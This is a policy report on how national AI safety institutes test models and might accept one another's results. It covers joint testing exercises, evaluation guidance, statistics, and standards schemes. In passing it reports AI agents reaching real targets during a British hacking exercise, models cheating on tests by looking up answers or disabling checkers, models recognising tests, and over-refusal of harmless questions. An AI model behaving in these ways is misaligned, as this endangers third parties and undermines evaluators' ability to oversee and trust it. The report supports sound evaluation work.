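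Comparisons between languages are also weak, because each figure comes from a single run of 156 tasks. At a pass rate of 46%, the 95% margin of error from chance alone is about eight percentage points either way, and translation added more uncertainty. Translators had to decide which parts of a tool's code to translate, and they sometimes changed a name in the task but not in the matching tool, which made the tool fail. The larger model did better in English than in most other languages, but the smaller one didn't, and Seah and colleagues found no consistent pattern.

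The AI judges were poor substitutes for people. The better judge disagreed with human markers on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the weaker one on 23% to 41%. In one task, a user asked the agent to move money from stolen accounts into a personal one, and both judges classed the request as innocent. The judges were usually more lenient than people, although in Mandarin they were stricter. If one institute used human markers and another used an AI judge, that difference alone could change scores by more than the gap between two rival models.

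Human markers also disagreed at times, for example over whether it is safe for an agent to send a patient's details to a doctor without removing the name. The organisers recommend agreeing on such cases for each task before the test.

Two members tried variations. Korea changed the "temperature", a setting that controls how random a model's output is, and found no significant effect on the larger agent's safety. Larger models generally passed more often than smaller ones, with one exception in the fraud tasks that may have been the judge's error. France noticed that the judge's instructions included working out whether each task was malicious, which the testers already knew, and wrote a version without that step.

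The published report calls the agents only "Model A" and "Model B". This spares their developers embarrassment, but outsiders cannot repeat the test on the same models, as they could with Llama.

The British institute's list of its work for 2026 includes a joint exercise with the American institute but no new exercise by the whole Network. In July the two institutes published an assessment of the hacking skills of Kimi K3, an open-weight Chinese model, and found that it trailed the leading closed American models. Kimi K3 would suit a wider exercise well, because no member would need permission to test it.

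### The Network's first guidance

The members met in San Diego in December 2025 and published a list of agreed practices and open questions two months later. NIST announced the list in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*. The full guidance appeared in July 2026, when the members met in Seoul.

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, is written for outside evaluators who run existing tests, particularly newcomers. It covers only automated evaluations, in which software or an AI judge marks the answers. It excludes red teaming, studies of uplift, expert assessments of professional skills and tests of how a model tends to behave. It also excludes tests of agents, though it says many of the same practices apply to them. The guidance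 therefore leaves out most of the work for which the British institute is best known.

Evaluators should first write down why they are testing and define the skill precisely, including what the definition leaves out. For example, they could define it as "ability to answer graduate-level science questions" rather than "intelligence". If the skill has several parts, they should measure each separately. They should then explain why the test measures the skill, compare the test with existing ones, and acknowledge its limits.

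When choosing a test, evaluators should survey the public benchmarks, read some of the questions, and record what each benchmark claims to measure and how well the evidence supports that claim. They should avoid tests on which every leading model scores near the maximum, and check for contamination, which occurs when a model has seen the questions in training. A human score on the same test helps readers judge whether a model's score of 10% is good or bad.

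The members want testers to decide deliberately whether to automate, because those who do tend to drift towards skills that a machine can mark easily. Evaluators who use an AI judge should check a representative sample of its marks against human ones, which looks like a minimum after the third exercise.

The Network separates how a model produces its answers from how evaluators mark them. Evaluators should mark every model the same way, but prompts and settings can differ because a prompt that suits one model may make another perform worse. Testing conditions should also resemble real use where practical, and evaluators should balance thoroughness against cost.

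Evaluators may adjust prompts and settings to get a fair measure of what a model can do, but not on the questions they use for the final score. Adjusting them on those questions is like letting a student practise on the actual exam paper, and the members call it one of the most common and serious mistakes. They suggest setting aside two to five questions for early exploration, using 70–80% of the questions for adjustments, and keeping the remaining 20–30% unseen until the end.

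Under this advice, an evaluator with 200 questions would keep only about 50 for the final score. For a model that gets half of them right, the 95% margin of error would be about 14 points either way, compared with about seven if all 200 counted. The members call the percentages a rule of thumb and say that the absolute number of questions used for adjustments matters more. An evaluator with a small benchmark may do better to adjust prompts on questions from a similar test and save the whole benchmark for the final score.

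The test report should state the temperature and related settings, how much reasoning the model was allowed, which company hosted it, and whether safeguards were on. It should also describe any attempts to bypass those safeguards. Setting the temperature to zero does not make a model's outputs fully repeatable, because the host's servers can introduce small variations.

Evaluators should run each question several times, work out in advance how many questions they need, and choose a statistic that fits the test's purpose. An average suits a test of typical performance, while the worst case may matter more for a dangerous skill. Evaluators should also state how they combined repeated attempts into one score.

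Each version of a test needs its own number, so that readers can tell which version produced a result. Evaluators should start with small trial runs, keep full logs of what the model and the judge wrote, and label practice runs clearly so that nobody later mistakes them for real ones.

Models sometimes cheat on tests by searching for the answers online or disabling the part of a program that checks their work. In July 2026 AISI reported finding cheating in all of its hacking evaluations. The Network recommends reading transcripts, especially of odd or failed runs, and using software to search the rest. Evaluators should also compare early results with the developer's published scores, since a large gap may mean the host is running a faulty copy of the model. This check is sensible, but an evaluator who keeps making adjustments until the scores match is no longer independent.

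### Questions the members left open

The members do not yet know whether a cheaper, shorter version of a test counts as good practice, or which recommendations an evaluator with little money should follow first. On the second question, AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that France's institute advises testers to start from the decision that the result will inform and ask which results would change it. They can then begin with quick tests and investigate further only where these find something.

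Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, which is a harder problem. In the third joint exercise, one agent created a false identity as instructed and added that people should use "such simulations" responsibly. Evaluators can count remarks like that, but they have no reliable way to measure suspicions that don't appear in a model's output. The members also know of no dependable way to prevent a model from refusing harmless questions, which makes it appear less able than it is.

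*How should evaluators test AI systems as opposed to models*, from Singapore's AI safety institute, argues that tests of a whole product should fit its purpose and users. The same model may be safe in a homework helper and risky in a bank's customer service, where it can see accounts. Tailored tests give the product's owner more useful results, but those results are harder to compare with anyone else's. Two institutes could still use the same test for the model and add local tests for each product.

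The Network plans more guidance, particularly on agents. That guidance is overdue, because the Network's members ran an exercise on agents a year before the first guidance appeared.

### What ten runs can show

In the British institute's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, an early version finished 3 of 10 runs on one cyber range, a simulated network that the model tries to break into. A later checkpoint finished 6 of 10. A reader can easily see progress in this apparent doubling of the success rate, but each version had only 10 runs.

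A confidence interval gives the range of true success rates that fit the result reasonably well. The Wilson interval suits small samples. For an observed rate p in n runs, with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, it has

- a centre at (p + z²/2n) ÷ (1 + z²/n)
- a half-width of z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

For 3 successes in 10 runs, the centre is 0.356 and the half-width is 0.248, so the interval runs from about 11% to 60%. For 6 in 10, the centre is 0.572 and the half-width is 0.260, so it runs from about 31% to 83%. The intervals overlap widely, and both checkpoints could plausibly have the same true rate, such as 45%.

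Comparing the two results directly is more reliable than checking whether their intervals overlap. If the checkpoints were equally good and 9 of the 20 runs succeeded in total, chance would produce a gap of three or more successes about 37% of the time. Ten runs of each checkpoint therefore cannot establish an improvement or rule one out. The institute would need about 42 runs of each to have an 80% chance of detecting a real rise in the success rate from 30% to 60%, and runs on a cyber range are slow and expensive.

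Ten runs can still show that a model is able to finish the range. One genuine success proves it can do so under those conditions, and the early version had three. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) calls this a lower bound on what the model can do. Ten failures are weaker evidence, because the model's true success rate could still be as high as about 28%, which is far too high to reassure a power station's operators.

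More runs would not correct a difference in method. If the institute had given the later checkpoint a larger token budget, a thousand runs would measure the combined effect of both changes precisely but would not show how much each contributed.

### Shared software

Institutes that use the same software avoid some of these differences. In spring 2024, Britain released its testing framework, Inspect, for anyone to use. It sends prompts to a model, lets the model use tools, marks the answers and keeps the logs. Singapore has a similar framework called Moonshot, which it used to run the fraud and leak tests in the third exercise. In the 2024 pilot, the institutes tried both frameworks to see how well they worked together.

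Britain has since added dozens of ready-made tests, a kit for isolating agents from other computers, and Inspect Scout, which helps testers search transcripts. In June 2026 it published its Engineering Playbook, which made more of its evaluation software public. Later that year it released optstop, a program that keeps testing where a result is uncertain and stops where it is precise enough. Small institutes can now start with these tools, which took Britain years to build.

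Shared software makes a result easier to repeat but doesn't guarantee that it is correct. Two institutes using the same version of Inspect can still choose different prompts and token limits. If the shared code contains an error, both institutes will make it and wrongly treat their agreement as confirmation. The 2024 teams found their faulty settings because their results differed. For the most important tests, it is worth having at least one institute write its own code.

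### What a report must state

Another institute can compare its own result with a published one only if it knows the following:

- the purpose of the test and the exact skill it measures
- the model's version or checkpoint, the date, and who hosted it
- whether safeguards were on, and what the testers did to get round them
- the version of the test, the number of tasks, the language, and who checked any translation
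- the prompts, including worked examples, and how far the testers adjusted them beforehand
- the tools available to the model, including internet access
- the limits on time, tokens and reasoning
- the number of attempts, how they became one score, and the rule for stopping
- who or what marked the answers, and how often an AI judge agreed with people
- the margin of error
- any refusals, cheating, technical failures, discarded runs, or signs that the model recognised a test

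Institutes cannot publish every detail of their tests, because some prompts are dangerous and models may train on published questions. In ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, Canada's institute argues for giving readers enough information to understand and trust a result, but accepts "selective disclosure", which means withholding dangerous material such as data on chemical weapons or successful jailbreaks.

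However, most items on the list, such as the token limit and the number of attempts, would not help a terrorist. An institute could publish those, including in the public repository promised in Paris, and send the dangerous ones to trusted partners through a secure channel. Where a developer's terms prevent even that, the institute can at least state in its report which items are missing.

### Keeping the test itself safe

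A test that goes beyond its intended limits can endanger people and make its results unreliable. Both happened in July 2026, when AI agents in the British institute's hacking exercise went after real targets.

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), published in August, gives a fuller account than the first news stories. The press figures of 10 and 122 refer to runs, not AI systems. The institute had tested only seven models, on two cyber ranges. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions that investigators catalogued, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. The most serious attempts failed, but the institute admitted that several failed only because a person was alert.

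No agent broke out of its test environment. The institute had allowed internet access to match what a human attacker would have. It had accepted that risk with weaker models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. Some instructions were also faulty and led agents to believe they could not solve the task by permitted means, but some agents misbehaved even when they had what they needed.

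General security monitoring flagged the behaviour on 28 July, about three days after it began. The institute stopped the runs within an hour and paused its riskiest hacking tests.

The incident also made the results less reliable as measurements, because one agent left behind accounts and files that later agents found and used. The formulas for confidence intervals assume that runs are independent, and these were not. According to the published figures, nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs went out of bounds, but that fraction is not a reliable estimate of how often the model does so in general.

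On 1 October the institute reported that it had made three changes and could resume most of its testing. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes them as the first phase of longer work, with help from the National Cyber Security Centre:

1. It has tightened control of internet access. Under the plan it set out in August, testers must justify giving a model access each time.
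2. It monitors evaluations while they run. The system it planned would flag or block an action outside the task as it happens, so that nobody has to discover it days later.
3. It has reassessed how it designs tests and their surroundings. Designers are to assume that a capable model may exceed its instructions, and to check that it can solve the task in the intended way.

The Network had already recommended switching off internet access where a test does not need it, mainly to stop models from looking up answers. The British case is a stronger reason to do so. Developers have begun to insist on similar precautions. Anthropic now requires outside organisations that test versions of its models with reduced hacking safeguards to isolate their systems, keep them offline by default, check them beforehand and monitor the models throughout, according to Dey's Reuters report, *Anthropic resumes external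 cyber tests after Claude AI hacks*. A small institute that cannot afford round-the-clock monitoring may no longer qualify for access to the models it most wants to test.

Safer tests can be less realistic. A model without internet access may score lower than it would in a criminal's hands, and a model given a simulated internet may detect that it is fake. The British institute used simulations in September to study whether OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra would launch similar attacks, and found that it did so more often than OpenAI's earlier models. Other institutes could repeat that comparison if they had the model and the code, because the simulation can be rerun without endangering anyone.

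The changes also make it harder to compare new results with old ones. If a model tested in November scores below one tested in June, it may be less capable, or it may have scored lower because it had no internet access. The institute can find out by retesting the June model under the new rules, if the developer still gives the institute access to it.

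## How one country's test results come to be accepted in another

Two institutes that use the same method can compare their results, but neither government has to act on what the other's testers found. Countries usually get to that point in three stages:

1. Same method: their laboratories run a test in the same way, so a gap between two results reflects a real difference between the things they tested.
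2. Trusted competence: each country is satisfied that the other's laboratories work properly and report honestly, normally because someone has inspected them.
3. Accepted results: each country uses the other's results without repeating the test. Mutual recognition is a formal arrangement to do this.

AI evaluators are still working on a common method. The Network's guidance of July 2026 covers automated tests of language models but not red teaming or agents. The Network's members trust one another to some degree. They made Britain its coordinator in December 2025, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. In May 2026, the British and Australian institutes agreed to share research findings. But a government that receives a finding has not promised to rely on it, and there is no public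 scheme yet for inspecting an AI institute's laboratory.

Britain and Canada have come closest to promising recognition. Under their renewed partnership of October 2026, they plan to develop standards "to enable recognition and broad uptake of appropriate AI security practices", according to the Cabinet Office. Canada might, for example, accept a British-approved way of protecting a model from theft. The announcement does not mention accepting each other's test results.

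### How older fields did it

| Scheme | Who inspects the laboratories | What other countries accept | What it excludes |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD Mutual Acceptance of Data (chemicals) | National inspectorates, which teams from other countries check | Data from non-clinical safety tests | Clinical trials, and the decision whether a chemical is safe enough to sell |
| Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement (IT security) | National certification bodies, which check one another | A security certificate for one version of a product | Most certificates at higher levels of assurance; a country may also refuse one where classified information is at stake |
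| Accreditation under ISO/IEC 17025 (any field) | National accreditation bodies, which evaluate one another | The laboratory's competence in a list of named tests | Tests not on the list, approval of the product, and any duty on regulators to accept a result |

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, adopted Mutual Acceptance of Data in 1981 so that chemical companies would not have to repeat safety tests, many of them on animals, in every country where they wanted to sell. The OECD's Test Guidelines describe how to run each test, such as one for skin irritation. Its Principles of Good Laboratory Practice cover how a laboratory plans, records and archives a study. American regulators had drawn up similar rules in the 1970s after discovering that a large contract laboratory, Industrial Bio-Test, had faked some of its data.

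National inspectors visit the laboratories regularly and can audit a single study by comparing its report with the archived records. If a laboratory followed both sets of rules, the other governments in the system must accept its data. They can still draw their own conclusions from it, so one government can ban a chemical that another allows with a warning label. Countries outside the OECD can join once their inspectorates have passed a review, and India, Brazil and South Africa have done so.

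The Common Criteria are published requirements for judging the security of products such as firewalls and smart cards. The maker states what its product protects against, and a licensed, usually private, laboratory tests that claim. A national certification body supervises the work and issues the certificate. About 30 countries recognise these certificates, but since 2014 generally only up to the second of seven assurance levels. They recognise certificates up to the fourth level when the laboratory has used detailed requirements that experts from several countries wrote together. Governments were more willing to trust one another's laboratories where they had first agreed exactly what to test.

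A Common Criteria certificate applies to one version of a product in a stated configuration. After a small update, the maker can submit an analysis of what changed and keep the certificate. A major change requires a new evaluation.

ISO/IEC 17025 is an international standard for laboratories that test anything from drinking water to concrete. Assessors from an accreditation body, such as UKAS in Britain, watch staff at work and check their equipment, methods and estimates of uncertainty. Laboratories also take part in proficiency tests, in which several of them measure the same sample and compare results.

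The AI institutes' joint test of Llama in 2024 was an informal proficiency test. Organisers of such tests often give each laboratory a score

z = (x − X) ÷ σ

where x is the laboratory's result, X is the agreed value and σ is the spread the organisers consider acceptable. A score beyond 3 in either direction means that the laboratory should look for a fault. On the maths benchmark, the average of the British and American results was 95.6%. If the organisers had set σ at 1.5 percentage points, Singapore's first result of 89.9% would have scored −3.8, which would have told the team to check its settings. Its corrected result of 96.2% would have scored 0.4.

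### What carries over to AI

AI institutes could separate data from decisions almost exactly as the chemical scheme does, so that governments that disagree about regulation could still share test results. For example, Canada could accept a British finding that a model completed a simulated attack in six of ten runs, and still disagree with Britain about whether the model was too dangerous to use.

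Proficiency tests would also work, because every laboratory can download an identical copy of an open-weight model. Even the best-equipped institute would benefit from inspection. Assessors would normally ask how a laboratory prevents one test from contaminating the next, a safeguard that failed in the British hacking exercise of July 2026.

The speed at which AI systems change is harder to deal with. A sound toxicity study can remain useful for decades because the chemical stays the same, but a developer can replace a model within weeks and change its filters overnight. A Common Criteria evaluation, by comparison, often takes months. This gap may widen, as the AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published on 30 November 2026, warns that using AI to build AI could speed up progress beyond people's ability to measure it. Countries could save time by approving laboratories in advance,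 so that a result on a new model would count as soon as the laboratory reported it. Each report would also need an expiry date and a list of changes that would invalidate it sooner.

Secrecy is a problem at the second stage, when countries check that a laboratory is competent. According to techUK (2024), the British institute decided early on not to publish detailed results and methods, to prevent manipulation. In the chemical scheme, an inspector can open the laboratory's archive. An AI inspector would need a security clearance to do the same, and Britain could arrange one more easily for a Canadian than for a Kenyan or a Brazilian. Fewer foreign partners could therefore inspect the tests that draw on secret government information, which are the tests for which a government institute is most needed.

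Few laboratories have access to the newest models. A government that doubts a toxicity study can usually buy the chemical and pay for another study. It cannot buy an unreleased model for retesting, so it depends more on the first laboratory and has fewer ways to check its work. Mutual recognition also could not have made up for Britain's lack of access to Mythos 5.1 in September 2026.

### The proposed British standards

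On 30 November Prime Minister Burnham's office announced that the institute would "publish details on new international standards for discussion" before the G20 leaders met in Florida. The institute had not yet published them in early December, but its letter to Burnham gives some idea of the contents. According to the business news site Inc. Russia, which cites the letter, the institute planned to draft voluntary industry standards on monitoring frontier models, openness about automated AI research, and risk management.

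All these subjects concern how developers behave. Mutual recognition also needs standards for testers, so even if every government adopted the British drafts, they might still not know whether to trust one another's results. The drafts could help indirectly if they lead developers to keep better records of how a model changes, because a foreign official could then match a test report to the product on sale.

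In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, published in October 2026, the AI Security Institute says it hopes to work with developers and others to establish best practice that "could later inform formal technical standards". It adds that it is not seeking to impose requirements on developers, and that some risks now emerge during development, before the usual pre-release test.

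Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said in Delhi on 3 December that Britain would work with India and others on technical standards through the G20, according to Asianet Newsable's *UK to Work With India on Developing International AI Safety Standards*. India would be a useful partner because it already takes part in both the chemical and the Common Criteria schemes. Quick results are unlikely, however. Enikos, citing Politico, expects Britain to begin private talks on the Manchester Compact at the Florida meeting but make no substantive move in public.

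American opposition may matter less here than for other parts of Burnham's plan, because accreditation could use bodies that already exist. Before the summit, a White House official said Washington would press G20 members not to set up new bodies to oversee AI, as Stan (2026) reported in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI*. But in July the United States was negotiating its own voluntary standards with companies for releasing advanced models, according to Stan's *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (2026). If the two countries' standards conflict, American developers will probably put their own government's first.

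### Standards bodies and industry

The main international forum for AI standards is SC 42, a joint committee of two standards organisations, ISO and the IEC. National standards bodies send experts to it and vote on its drafts. Its best-known AI standard, ISO/IEC 42001, describes how an organisation should manage its AI work. A company can obtain a certificate under it, but the certificate covers the company's procedures, not what a particular model can do. A new ISO standard commonly takes about three years to develop, during which a developer may release several generations of models.

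The European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC are writing standards to support the EU AI Act. Once the EU formally adopts a standard for this purpose, a company that follows it is legally presumed to comply with the duties the standard covers. Britain's national standards body remained a member of both organisations after Brexit, so British experts can still help write standards that affect access to the EU market. CEN and CENELEC missed their original deadline of April 2025 for standards on high-risk AI systems.

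Companies have started a quicker project. In June 2026 the Linux Foundation (2026) launched the Appia Foundation to write open specifications for checking whether AI models and products conform to standards. Its supporters include OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Siemens and Nemko, a testing and certification company. Assessors would check an organisation only against the modules that apply to it. A model developer's evidence that it met those modules would then pass to the businesses that build on the model, according to Computer Weekly's *Linux Foundation launches Appia Foundation*.

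This would spare a hospital from having to test a model's knowledge of chemical weapons, which it could not do itself. But evidence about a model does not always apply to a product built on it. If the hospital's supplier retrains the model on medical records, for example, the retraining may weaken the safeguards the assessor checked.

OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* explains why the company helped found Appia. OpenAI hopes that a shared technical language will let national and international institutions trust each other's work, and it wants a network of national institutes to agree on methods and "recognize trusted evidence". This would be a form of mutual recognition. OpenAI would benefit commercially, as chemical companies did, because one accepted test costs less than a separate test in every market. Governments would have to stop developers from choosing the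 most lenient laboratory.

OpenAI has also publicly supported Singapore's institute. In September 2026 the country's digital minister, Josephine Teo, called it "encouraging" that an OpenAI article on building AI safety standards had highlighted the institute, according to CNA's *Singapore backs international call for greater frontier AI safeguards*. This support may help Singapore when it proposes test methods to other countries, but it does not accredit the institute or oblige anyone to accept its results. A developer also has a conflict of interest when it endorses a body that tests its models.

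### A London report with two foreign readers

Suppose a developer gives the British institute a new model three weeks before release. The testers find that the model completes a simulated attack on a corporate network in six of ten runs with its safeguards off, and that they need nine hours to get past the safeguards when they are on. Two other public bodies want to rely on the institute's report. A Canadian ministry wants to use the model to help staff answer questions about benefits, and the European Commission's AI Office is examining whether the developer has dealt with the model's systemic risks.

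The two readers would first need permission to see the results. Britain's published memorandum with Google DeepMind has no clause on sharing results with another country, so under similar terms the institute would probably have to ask the developer before sharing them. Once they had access, the readers would look for different things.

| Question | Canadian ministry | EU regulator |
|---|---|---|
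| Is it the same model? | Confirmation that the tested version matches the one it would buy, or a list of changes | Records that link the tested version to the one on the EU market |
| Do the tests fit the purpose? | Tests in French and English, with the ministry's own software and typical questions | Tests of the systemic risks that the AI Act covers |
| Was the method sound? | A summary, with advice from Canada's institute | The full method, logs and margins of error, so that its own experts can check them |
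| Are the testers competent? | An assurance from Canada's institute, ideally after a joint test | Evidence of their qualifications and their independence from the developer |
| What about secret findings? | A briefing through Five Eyes channels | Evidence that it can put to the developer, which has a right to reply |

The ministry's task is easier because, as a customer, it does not have to prove anything in court. It could accept the British findings on hacking and weapons, which it could not reproduce, and run its own tests for wrong answers about benefits and for leaks of personal data. The nine-hour figure would mean little if the developer had changed the safeguards before launch, so the ministry would want that test repeated on the final version.

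The Commission could immediately use the report as a reason to ask the developer for information or to begin its own evaluation. Fining the developer based on the report would be much harder, because the developer could challenge the method in court and the Commission cannot compel a British government body to hand over its logs. The 2020 trade agreement between Britain and the EU does not solve this, because it contains no general mutual recognition of product testing.

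The developer could make things simpler by submitting the London report as evidence of the independent evaluation that the EU's code of practice calls for. It would then be responsible for supplying the missing records. The regulator would still decide whether the evidence was good enough, and might want certain tests repeated.

A standard cover sheet stating which system the institute tested and how would help readers of the results. OpenAI already recommends that outside evaluators disclose these details. Governments could agree on a cover sheet long before they agreed on the tests.

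### Whether early standards would fix poor tests in place

Critics of early standards have good evidence. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that OpenAI helped found, says in its brief *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* that the science of measuring AI safety is "relatively immature". If governments had set a pass mark in 2024 on that year's benchmarks, many later models would have scored near the maximum, and the mark would have been little use for judging their dangers.

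Outdated tests can also stay in use for a long time once several countries depend on them. The OECD's original chemical guidelines included the LD50 test, in which laboratories found the dose that killed half of a group of animals. In 1992 the OECD approved an alternative that used fewer animals, but it did not delete the old guideline until the end of 2002. AI institutes would need to replace outdated tests faster than that.

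Supporters can reply that governments need not standardise the test itself. ISO/IEC 17025 covers how a laboratory works and lets it choose a method if it can show the method is valid. AI institutes could likewise agree on record-keeping, reporting and proficiency tests while continuing to write harder questions. Delay also has a drawback, since officials already make decisions using test reports that follow no common rules.

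Trust in a foreign laboratory's competence may not be enough for officials to accept its results. In the Common Criteria scheme, countries recognised higher levels of assurance only where they had agreed on detailed requirements. If two well-run AI laboratories used different hacking tests, officials could not compare their reports, even if both were honest. A reasonable course would be to standardise reports and inspections now, give any shared test an expiry date, and wait to set pass marks until institutes know which scores predict real harm.

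### States without an institute

Most countries have no AI institute. Under mutual recognition, they could find themselves accepting test results from Britain, the United States and a few others, with no say in what those countries test. A test that reflects British priorities may miss a type of fraud common in Nigeria or a weakness in a language that none of the testers speaks. Rich countries could also present the standards as neutral even though their own companies find them easiest to meet.

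Countries that can't test AI models themselves already depend on others. Without an outside test, they have to take the developer's word, and a foreign institute's report at least gives them something to compare it with. They would also still make their own decisions if governments followed the chemical-testing scheme and accepted each other's test data but not the conclusions drawn from it. Britain helped found the Common Criteria arrangement but has stopped issuing certificates and now only accepts those of other members, so even a country with strong expertise may prefer to rely on foreign laboratories.

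A country can also build some capacity cheaply. The UK AI Security Institute's Engineering Playbook describes software that organisations can use as a model for "building their own AISI". A small team could use it to test open-weight models in local languages, but the software does not provide access to closed models or the experts needed to judge an answer about weapons.

Governments have at least acknowledged the problem. In September 2026, the leaders called for all regions to have access to expertise and "trusted evaluation", according to CNA. They also urged United Nations members to explore an international institution that would set standards and help verify them. Before any such institution exists, the countries that run laboratories could give those that accept their results a vote on the standards and the right to request an audit of a doubtful report. They could also let those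 countries choose the languages and risks covered in part of each joint test.
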